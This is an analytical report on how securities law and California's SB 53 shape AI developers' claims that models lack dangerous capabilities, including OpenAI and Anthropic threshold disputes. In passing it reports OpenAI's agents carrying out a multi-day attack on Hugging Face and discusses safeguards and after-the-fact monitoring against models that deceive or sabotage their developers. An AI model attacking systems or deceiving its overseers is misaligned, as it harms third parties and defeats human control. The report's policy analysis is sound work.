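The Supreme Court rejected a similarly simple test in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). The maker of a cold remedy had assured investors that the product was safe, despite receiving reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports could not matter to investors because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. It said that whether such reports matter to investors depends on their source, content and context, and it did not require companies to disclose every complaint.

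A lack of statistical significance therefore wouldn't excuse the developer for leaving out the four near misses. The same applies to trials of biological uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models did better at growing cells than novices without them, but the difference fell just short of significance. A developer that cited such a trial as "no evidence of uplift" could mislead readers who would have wanted to know about that result.

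A developer could avoid the problem by not mentioning network attacks. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another securities rule required the company to speak. A half-truth does violate it. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert.

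Under that rule, the developer with four near misses is safer saying nothing than writing "we found no evidence". Section 11 is stricter because it also imposes liability for omitting facts that the company had to put in its registration statement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but by the logic of *Macquarie*, leaving something out of that summary would not by itself give investors a fraud claim.

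### Does the developer have to correct itself?

Once the developer hears about the September demonstration, it may have to correct or update its earlier claim. Several federal appeals courts recognise a duty to correct, which applies when a company learns that a statement of fact was false when the company made it. A duty to update, which would apply when later events make an accurate statement misleading, is more controversial. A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the duty to correct and rejected the duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), but some other courts recognise a narrow duty to update.

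The flat claim needs correcting because the model had the ability in January. The hedged claim probably doesn't, since the developer had in fact found no evidence. The bounded claim doesn't either, because the tests happened as described and the researchers used a method the developer said it had not tested. Hedging thus lets the developer avoid a retraction, even though readers in September need the news just as much.

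The law judges any new statement by what the developer knows when making it. If a salesman repeats the flat claim in October, the company can no longer say it made an honest mistake. Leaving the January system card online is less risky. The Securities and Exchange Commission advised in 2008 that a company doesn't repeat an old statement merely by keeping it on its website, as long as readers can tell that it is old. The bounded claim includes its date, so readers can easily tell.

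### Warnings about a risk that has already happened

Developers often add general warnings, such as "our models may have capabilities that testing does not detect". These can help against a charge of fraud. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving. Tesla had warned that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing. Pao and colleagues explain that the court held these warnings weakened any inference that Tesla had missed its deadlines because of fraud.

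A warning can mislead if it describes something as a possibility when the company knows it has already happened. The Ninth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this principle to Facebook, following its 2021 decision about Google's parent company, Alphabet. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023) quotes the court's view that Facebook had presented the risk as "purely hypothetical". The warning could be misleading even if Facebook didn't yet know how much harm would follow.

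The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook in the case, objects that such warnings are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. The U.S. Department of Justice took the opposite side. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without a decision, so the disagreement remains. Facebook's petition, as summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), described three positions among the appeals courts. One court never requires companies to disclose past instances of a risk, six require it only if the company knows the event will harm its business, and the Ninth Circuit takes a third approach, which Facebook called an outlier.

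In the example, the January warning about undetected capabilities is honest, because the developer doesn't know of any. Suppose the four researchers report their result privately and the developer repeats the warning in its October report to investors. In the Ninth Circuit, the repeated warning could be misleading, even if nobody has yet used the model to attack anyone. If the researchers had published their result, investors would already know about it, and the warning would be less likely to mislead them.

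The wording of a hedge matters too. "We found no evidence" is a statement of fact about the developer's records, so the four near misses could contradict it. "We do not have definitive evidence", which OpenAI used about GPT-5, would be harder to attack. It implies that weaker evidence may exist, and under *Omnicare* a company can protect itself by making clear how tentative its belief is. Whether the phrase makes that clear enough would depend on the rest of the document.

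### Why "Level 4" was riskier than "fully driverless"

Investors who sued General Motors and Cruise objected to the description of Cruise's cars as "fully driverless". The cars had no driver inside, but people in a remote centre helped them. According to the investors, Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025) that this did not contradict "fully driverless". The companies had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no safety driver in the car, and both Cruise and the press had disclosed the remote help.

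"Level 4" comes from a published engineering standard, so the court had specific requirements to check. A Level 4 car must perform the whole driving task itself under the conditions it is designed for. If something goes wrong, it must reach a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The cars did not meet the standard if, as the investors alleged, remote workers took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time and the cars often stalled in traffic or blocked emergency vehicles.

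"Fully driverless" and "Level 4" both suggested a car that drives itself, but only "Level 4" was tied to conditions that the facts could contradict. A company can defend a loose phrase by pointing to a narrow meaning on which it was true, but if it uses a defined term, it has to meet every part of the definition. For an AI developer, "no meaningful help to attackers" resembles "fully driverless", and "below our High threshold" resembles "Level 4". The developer therefore takes on more legal risk with the threshold claim, which tells readers more.

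The outcome depended on whether a statement's words had a meaning that the facts could contradict. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers for companies, instead see a contrast between plain English and technical language, and suggest that the court let the "Level 4" claims proceed because it felt unable to judge them. The opinion only partly supports this. The court left open whether the cars' stops were proper, but it worked through the standard in some detail. It also found that investors had plausibly challenged a claim in plain English, an executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", which was specific enough to rule out remote help.

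A precise claim can also protect its speaker if it is narrow. In the Tesla case, chief executive Elon Musk had said that people drove more safely with the technology's help, not that the technology drove more safely than people. He had also said that it still needed an attentive driver. The court relied on that distinction in rejecting the suit. The bounded claim in the example has the same advantage because it covers what one person with public tools could do, not what a team could do.

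Comparative claims are also hard to challenge in court. The Michigan court rejected a challenge to the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver" because the investors described the cars' mistakes but gave no figures for human drivers. Claims about uplift are comparative too. If a developer says that its model helps attackers no more than a search engine does, a plaintiff has to show both that the model helped an attacker and that the attacker would have got less far with a search engine.

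The ruling came before any trial, so it decided only whether the investors had alleged enough to continue. The "Level 4" claims went forward against Cruise and two of its executives. They failed against GM's executives, who had praised the technology and received general reports about it. The investors hadn't shown that these executives knew about the specific failures. In February 2026 the court dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The investors were still asking to proceed as a class that spring, according to Kim's *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026).

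### How a warning becomes evidence

A developer worried about false claims might warn as strongly as it can, but an opponent can use those warnings in a lawsuit. Four nonprofit groups did this on 12 November 2026. CBS News reported that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to try to block further development of AI models.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July attack by OpenAI's agents, then cites warnings from the companies and their leaders. It quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's registration statement, filed that week, which warned that the whole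 insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue from these warnings that the companies know that their systems are dangerous and that they cannot reliably control them.

A company's own statements are usually admissible against it, so the groups should have little trouble using these statements in court. Anthropic also had a reason under securities law to make one of them, since it could face liability for leaving a serious known risk out of its registration statement.

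The companies' best reply is that a warning shows care, not fault. Almost every useful technology has risks its makers know about, and liability depends on whether they took reasonable precautions, not on whether they knew of the danger. Predictions about the future of AI are also weak evidence about any particular product. And a company that warns the public of a danger isn't hiding it. If courts treated warnings as admissions of guilt, executives would stop giving them, and the public would know less about the risks.

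That reply is strong against remarks about AI in general but weaker against a warning about a particular model. Suppose that in January the developer had written "we cannot rule out that this model can attack well-defended networks", and in August a criminal used the model to break into a hospital. If the hospital sued for negligence, it would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and the January warning would nearly prove that. The hospital would also have to show that the developer took too few precautions and that better ones would have prevented the attack. The developer would have a good answer if it had applied the safeguards meant for a model with the capability, but not if it had released the model without them.

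A bounded claim can also be used against the developer. "We did not test what a team could do with its own tools" protects the developer against a charge of falsehood, but a hospital attacked by such a team could cite it as evidence that the developer knew about the gap in its testing. A flat claim gives the hospital no such admission, though the hospital could argue that the developer was careless to be so sure.

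American evidence rules address a similar problem. They generally stop injured people from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. A warning that a company publishes before an accident has no equivalent protection.

### What the developer's files would show

Given the same September demonstration, the developer's legal exposure would depend on the wording it had chosen and on what its records from January contained. The next table gives the likely result for each wording.

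| January records | Flat claim | Hedged claim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 serious attempts, all clear failures | False, but an honest mistake | True | True |
| Five casual attempts, all failures | False, without a good basis | Literally true, but probably misleading about the search | True if it gives the number, so readers can see how weak the test was |
| 300 attempts, with four near misses that the developer left out | False, with some evidence of recklessness | Probably misleading | Probably misleading about the results |
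| At least one complete attack | Knowingly false | Knowingly false | Knowingly false |

Whether SB 53's good-faith exception applies would probably depend on the developer's records. Test logs matter most because they show how hard the developer looked for the capability and how close the model came to demonstrating it. A court would want to know whether the testers removed the model's refusals, how many attempts they made, and whether they stopped when the results began to look bad.

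Staff objections count for more when they come from someone senior and expert. Under *Omnicare*, courts should consider the status and expertise of the lawyer who gave a warning. A memo from the head of the developer's cybersecurity team saying that the tests were too easy would be serious evidence, but the same complaint from a new recruit might not be if several experienced colleagues had answered it. Outside reviews could matter even more. If an independent tester had told the developer in December that a better-equipped team would probably succeed, "we believe" would no longer fit the information the company had.

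These records must be specific, and a fraud claim also requires that the right people saw them. In the earlier Tesla suit, according to Alston & Bird, an insider said the company's autopilot department "absolutely" knew that the statements were exaggerated, but the court found this too vague. General briefings were not enough against GM's executives either. The Michigan court said recklessness usually requires several obvious red flags. A tester's memo would therefore prove less if it never reached anyone responsible for the system card than if the card's author had read it. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep such memos from the people responsible for the card.

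Investors have to allege such facts before they can demand a company's files, so their cases often depend on information from former employees, regulators or outside testers. A state attorney general can usually demand documents during an investigation, before suing.

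## Has liability made absence claims vaguer in practice?

Nobody appears to have measured how liability affects the wording of claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. But accounting researchers have spent more than 20 years on the similar question of what public companies disclose when it becomes easier or harder for shareholders to sue them. Their results conflict, partly because companies treat good and bad news differently.

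### How public companies respond to the risk of lawsuits

In 1995 the US Congress made it harder to sue companies over forecasts that turn out wrong, partly by creating the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. If fear of lawsuits had been keeping companies quiet, they should then have forecast more. In 2001 Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared the forecasts of computer and drug companies before and after the change. After it, more companies forecast their sales and earnings, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at higher risk of lawsuits.

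The 1995 law covered public companies in general, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Technology companies also had much good news to forecast in the late 1990s. In 2018 Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang published a stronger test, based on state laws that took effect at different times and made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Affected companies then issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results.

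A year later, Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei reported the opposite. They studied three legal changes that altered the risk of lawsuits for some companies but not others. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when their risk of being sued fell and more when it rose, and most of the effect came from forecasts of bad news. This is plausible because shareholders can hardly accuse a company of hiding bad news it announced early.

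Being sued may also affect a company differently from the threat of a lawsuit. In 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies involved in 827 lawsuits over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005, gave investors less information afterwards.

An absence claim is good news about a model, while an announcement that the model has crossed a threshold is bad news. If AI developers behave like these companies, liability should make them say less about which capabilities their models lack and more about those they have or might have. The comparison is loose because most earnings forecasts prove right or wrong within about a year, and these studies mainly measured how much companies disclosed, not how vague they were.

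In 2011 Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman used word lists to score the tone of earnings announcements. Companies that shareholders sued had used more optimistic language than companies in similar circumstances, and plaintiffs tended to target the more optimistic statements. That gives companies a reason to tone down their language, but the study doesn't show that they did.

A 2016 study by Nelson and Adam Pritchard examined the risk warnings in companies' annual reports. US regulators made these warnings compulsory in 2005, but before then companies could include them voluntarily to gain protection under the safe harbour. In the voluntary period, companies at higher risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The other companies caught up after the warnings became compulsory. Liability therefore seems to have improved warnings when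 good ones gave companies legal protection.

Being specific may bring little legal benefit. In 2021 Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that judges and regulators were less likely to call risk warnings inadequate if the warnings were long and full of standard phrases.

### Two kinds of doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI was unsure whether the model was capable of advanced hacking or long-range autonomy. The company assumed that the model might be capable of advanced hacking but lacked long-range autonomy.

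OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. Two months earlier, it had written that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach" the same threshold.

The test results explain much of that change. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Consistency, which OpenAI had said GPT-5.2-Codex lacked, improved much less. OpenAI measures it with a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, where the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102.

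OpenAI took on real burdens when it hedged about hacking. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, sent some of them to a less capable model, and required frequent users of the riskier features to verify their identity. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the company for treating a model as High capability when it wasn't sure.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against a model that deceives the company or sabotages its work when staff use it. OpenAI argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and did not apply the full safeguards.

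OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model performs command-line tasks. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Other results in the card also suggested that the model could work independently for a long time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". These results don't prove that the model had enough autonomy to be dangerous, but without a threshold, nobody could say what result would have contradicted OpenAI's claim.

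OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model and took the results as evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring did not protect against harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for these safeguards, because the monitoring took place after the activity.

### The Midas Project's accusation

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group argued that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to require the safeguards against deception and sabotage. It said that even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company couldn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

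In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require both capabilities. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz agreed.

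OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before California enacted SB 53, so the law can't be the reason for the original wording. But the law made that wording more useful to OpenAI in 2026. If the framework had plainly required the safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI would have had to build them, delay the release, change the framework first or openly break its own rule.

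Mowshowitz also worried that SB 53 was punishing OpenAI for having good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A developer with a weaker framework and a less candid system card would have given critics much less evidence to use against it. He doubted that the fines would influence OpenAI much, writing that he wouldn't delay the release by even a day to avoid paying millions.

The argument resumed after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). But those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, not GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that the February claim was false.

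The two-and-a-half-day attack on a real company also started a dispute about whether those models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Several experts thought they had. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough.

In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's accusation. The formal investigation it later announced concerned the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In its November lawsuit, the office alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but that case centres on the same attack. No public decision on GPT-5.3-Codex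 appears to have followed, so developers still don't know how much ambiguity a court would excuse.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic made several claims in 2026 about whether its models had greatly sped up AI research. They are hard to compare because the company changed the threshold in February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe two earlier levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The new policy has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

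Anthropic had already used that measure to define the higher level, so the change removed the lower level. A model that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold in January but not in March. But outsiders can at least try to measure the pace of progress, whereas the old lower threshold depended heavily on what Anthropic's own staff thought.

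The February risk report relied partly on a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded in its May review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised its small sample, question framing and limited answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

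METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. But after the model's release, better evidence came from METR's own tests and from the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but its report didn't support it adequately. A law that punishes only false claims would not apply to it, but a rule requiring companies to substantiate their claims might.

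In November, METR was more critical of Anthropic's August risk report, saying that it had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't fully check either side's estimate.

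On 10 November Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so the statement is consistent with Anthropic's conclusions that Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. However, someone who read only the system cards would get a more reassuring picture.

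Securities law may have encouraged this admission, because Section 11 gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose bad news in its registration statement. Houston and his colleagues found the same pattern in earnings forecasts. But METR had published its estimate only five days earlier, and Anthropic could have changed its position for that reason alone.

The admission had also come to require less of Anthropic. Under the previous policy, once a model crossed even the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain that under the new policy, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

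The wording also makes the admission hard to prove wrong, because Anthropic may have sincerely expected the speed-up even if future models turn out to be less useful than it predicted.

### When a company's own rules discourage candour

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, said the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account published by the Midas Project. Crossing certain thresholds could have required Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

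The pressure he described came from Anthropic's own policy, not from the risk of lawsuits, and it encouraged more categorical absence claims rather than vaguer ones. In the running example, it increased the benefit of claiming that a capability was absent. When Anthropic made the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe, it reduced the incentive to deny crossing it. Williams and Freund share some critics' concern about dropping the commitment to pause, but on balance they prefer a policy that is honest about its limits to one the company wouldn't follow.

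A precise rule can also embarrass a developer without a lawsuit. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Because the rule included a number, anyone could see the conflict immediately. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

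SB 53 gave developers a legal reason to be careful about what they put in a framework. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher writes that the legal document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She is part of the Midas Project and has a stake in the argument, but no one disputes that there are two documents. The split is probably the clearest sign in either company's records that liability made a document less specific.

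It concerns commitments more than absence claims, however, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers voluntary documents and system cards.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each category, then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any.

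OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. It assessed both models under the older framework. But that framework, as the Midas Project pointed out, has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI made no comparable claim about that risk.

Carelessness, or a belief that California would not enforce SB 53 strictly, explains the missing tiers better than fear of the law does. A developer worried about the law would either have assigned the tiers or not have promised them, because promising the tiers and then omitting them gave the Midas Project an easy basis for a new accusation.

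### What lawyers recommend

Lawyers have openly advised companies to use less testable language. In June 2026, Pao and colleagues advised companies to check investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They also favour plain, non-technical wording after the Cruise ruling.

Some of their other advice would make absence claims better. They told companies to document the factual basis for each AI-related claim before making it, and to use technical terms consistently in every document. A developer that followed this advice would have good evidence for its claims, even if its public wording stayed vague.

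New state laws may widen that gap between public and private language. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to give regulators confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Pao and colleagues expect documents written for regulators to be more specific than public statements. If so, regulators could see precise absence claims more often, and the public less often.

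The advice shows what some lawyers recommend, not what AI developers have done. The lawsuits that prompted it are also still few. Pao and colleagues cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about seven in 2023. Such lawsuits can involve any company that describes its use of AI to investors.

### Does SB 53 discourage talk about risk?

People who follow AI policy debated this online around the time California enacted SB 53 in 2025. Critics of the ban on false statements argued that a company can comply by saying nothing about catastrophic risk, especially in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires it to raise the subject. Executives with views outside the mainstream might be especially cautious, because others are more likely to call those views misleading.

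Defenders replied that AI companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They also pointed out that SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They argued that if a company has to make fairly detailed statements, penalizing those that are false and made in bad faith should do more good than harm.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different statements. The disclosure requirement limits developers' ability to stay silent in system cards but not on podcasts, and it does little to keep them from being vague anywhere.

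Companies kept talking about catastrophe after SB 53 took effect, as the stark warning in Anthropic's registration statement shows. But nobody knows what they would have said without the law, and securities law pushed Anthropic to disclose risks in that document, against any pressure from SB 53 to say less.

### Other reasons for hedging

Some hedges predate SB 53. In May 2025, four months before California enacted it, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, despite a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this a "grey zone" and expected it to last a long time. A developer in that position can't honestly make an unqualified claim in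 either direction.

The next table compares some claims from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Date | Model and capability | Claim | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, biology | No "definitive evidence" | Applied the High safeguards |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, cybersecurity | "Does not reach High" | Continued existing safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" High | Applied the High safeguards against misuse |
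| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | No evidence yet | Did not apply the full safeguards for internal use |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, AI self-improvement | "Does not reach High" | Treated the model as below High |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, AI research | "Not close to substituting" for senior staff | Treated the threshold as not crossed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, AI self-improvement | "Does not reach the High threshold" | Treated the model as below High |

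OpenAI hedged its claims about GPT-5 in 2025, before SB 53, and still makes firm claims about thresholds now. Developers therefore did not simply switch from firm claims to hedged ones after the law, but these examples are too few to establish a trend.

Growing capabilities explain OpenAI's statements about cybersecurity especially well. In December 2025 it placed its best coding model below High. In February it couldn't rule out High, and by September it had announced that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. A developer whose models were steadily improving would likely make statements in this order. If fear of liability were the main influence, the company would more likely have kept using vague language.

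The claim about long-range autonomy is harder to explain by capability or caution alone. OpenAI wrote that it lacked evidence, as it had written about GPT-5, but this time it didn't apply the full safeguards. A hedge that leads a developer to accept extra costs is probably sincere, but readers have more reason to suspect a strategic choice when the hedge saves money. Here, though, the saving came from avoiding work under the framework, and OpenAI would have had that incentive without SB 53. The law could even have weakened the incentive by making it riskier to skip the safeguards.

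Developers may also change thresholds for sound technical reasons. Anthropic had found its old thresholds hard to use, and OpenAI may have meant to require both capabilities. Outsiders would need drafts and internal messages from before each dispute to know how much legal advice influenced the changes.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have compared absence claims from before and after January 2026, both for developers that SB 53 covers and for those it doesn't. If only the covered developers' wording became vaguer, the law would be a plausible cause. If both groups' wording changed by the same amount, a shared cause such as better models would be more likely.

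The researchers would first need to classify each claim as flat, hedged, bounded or unfalsifiable, preferably without knowing who wrote it or when. They would also need to record the test results behind each claim. A developer whose model scores 20% on a hacking test can honestly deny that the model is dangerous more firmly than one whose model scores 80%, so they should compare claims with similar evidence.

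Suppose the share of hedged claims rose from 40% to 60% among covered developers and from 30% to 45% among the others. The increases are 20 and 15 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the law is 5 points. But with only 30 claims from each group in each period, the margin of error is about 35 points either way. To reduce it to 10 points, researchers would need about 360 claims per group per period, and even more in practice because developers often repeat their wording from one system card to the next.

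Finding a fair comparison group would be harder still. Developers that SB 53 doesn't cover generally have weaker models and less reason to hedge. Smaller frontier developers, which don't face the law's fines, would be a closer match, but there are probably too few of them for a statistical study.

A better approach might be to compare claims within the same system card. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk covers statements about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, but generally not statements about its ability to give bad medical advice. If a developer became vaguer only about the risks that the law covers, a general change in its writing style could not explain the difference. Improvements in its models might still explain it, because the models may have come closer to the thresholds for those risks than for others.

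SB 53's start date also makes a before-and-after comparison difficult, because developers knew in September 2025 that the law was coming and could have adapted early. Any change in wording could also reflect the EU's rules for new general-purpose models, which started to apply in August 2025, or Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. New York's law will allow another comparison when it takes effect in January 2027, although many of the developers it covers are already subject to SB 53.

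## What rules would reward precise absence claims?

A developer that describes its tests precisely gives critics and plaintiffs more to use against it than one that writes "we found no evidence". A rule rewards precision only if it makes a precise claim safer for an honest developer than such a hedge. Some proposals would do this, but others protect both kinds of claim equally, so developers would have as much reason to hedge as before.

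### A bounded claim written out

The claim in the next table is invented, including its numbers. It is about the January version of a model and its ability to attack computer networks.

| Part | Wording | Who could refute it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a company network with active defenders and copy a marked file, with no human help after the first instruction | Security experts, by showing that real attacks are easier than this |
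| Assumed user | One person with a computer science degree, public tools and $5,000 of computing time | Anyone who fits the description and succeeds repeatedly |
| Elicitation effort | Six testers worked for 1,200 hours. They removed refusals, added web search and retrained the model on simpler attacks. | An auditor or former employee, from the logs |
| Test sensitivity | We hid the ability to do simpler attacks in 40 copies of an older model. Spending ten hours on each, testers found it in 34 (85%, 95% interval 70% to 94%). | Another team, by hiding abilities that the testers miss more often |
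| Result | No success in 300 attempts, each on a different network. With 95% confidence, the success rate is below 1%. | An outside tester, by getting ten successes on 300 similar networks |
| Decision rule | One success would have led us to apply the extra safeguards. We gave this rule to a government institute before testing. | The institute, from its copy |
| Expiry | 31 July, or earlier if a new public technique raises the model's score on a named hacking test by ten points | Anyone who runs the named test |

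A reader who starts from a 30% chance that the model has the capability can now calculate how much the result lowers that chance. With a sensitivity of 85%, it falls to 6%. With the ends of the interval, it falls to between about 2% and 11%.

The 85% sensitivity is the least certain number in the claim. It may be too low, because each copy got only ten hours of testing, far less than the testers spent on the real model. But it could also be too high, because planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, and these attacks were simpler than the one in the claim. Overall, 85% is probably optimistic.

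The expiry date takes almost no effort to include, yet many researchers omit even the date of a test. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited gave a test date.

### Why this developer would still hedge

In the running example, a flat claim is worth 10 − 50q and a generous hedge is worth 8 − 5q. If the bounded claim earns 9, costs 0.5 to prepare and carries a penalty of 40 when the capability surfaces, it is worth 8.5 − 20q. Its penalty is higher than the hedge's 10 because opponents can quote the details as admissions. The next table shows the values for the developer above, whose q is 6%, and how three changes would affect them.

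| Change | Flat claim | Hedged claim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Preparing a bounded claim costs nothing | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| The bounded claim carries no penalty | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| A hedge earns 30% of the gain instead of 80% | 7.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 |

Without a rule change, the developer hedges even though it has good evidence it could publish. Making paperwork cheaper is barely enough to change that choice. Removing the penalty does more, but reducing what the developer gains by hedging has by far the largest effect. These results depend on made-up amounts, but the reason for the last one applies generally. A developer with a good test faces only a small expected penalty, so removing it achieves little.

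### Reporting standards

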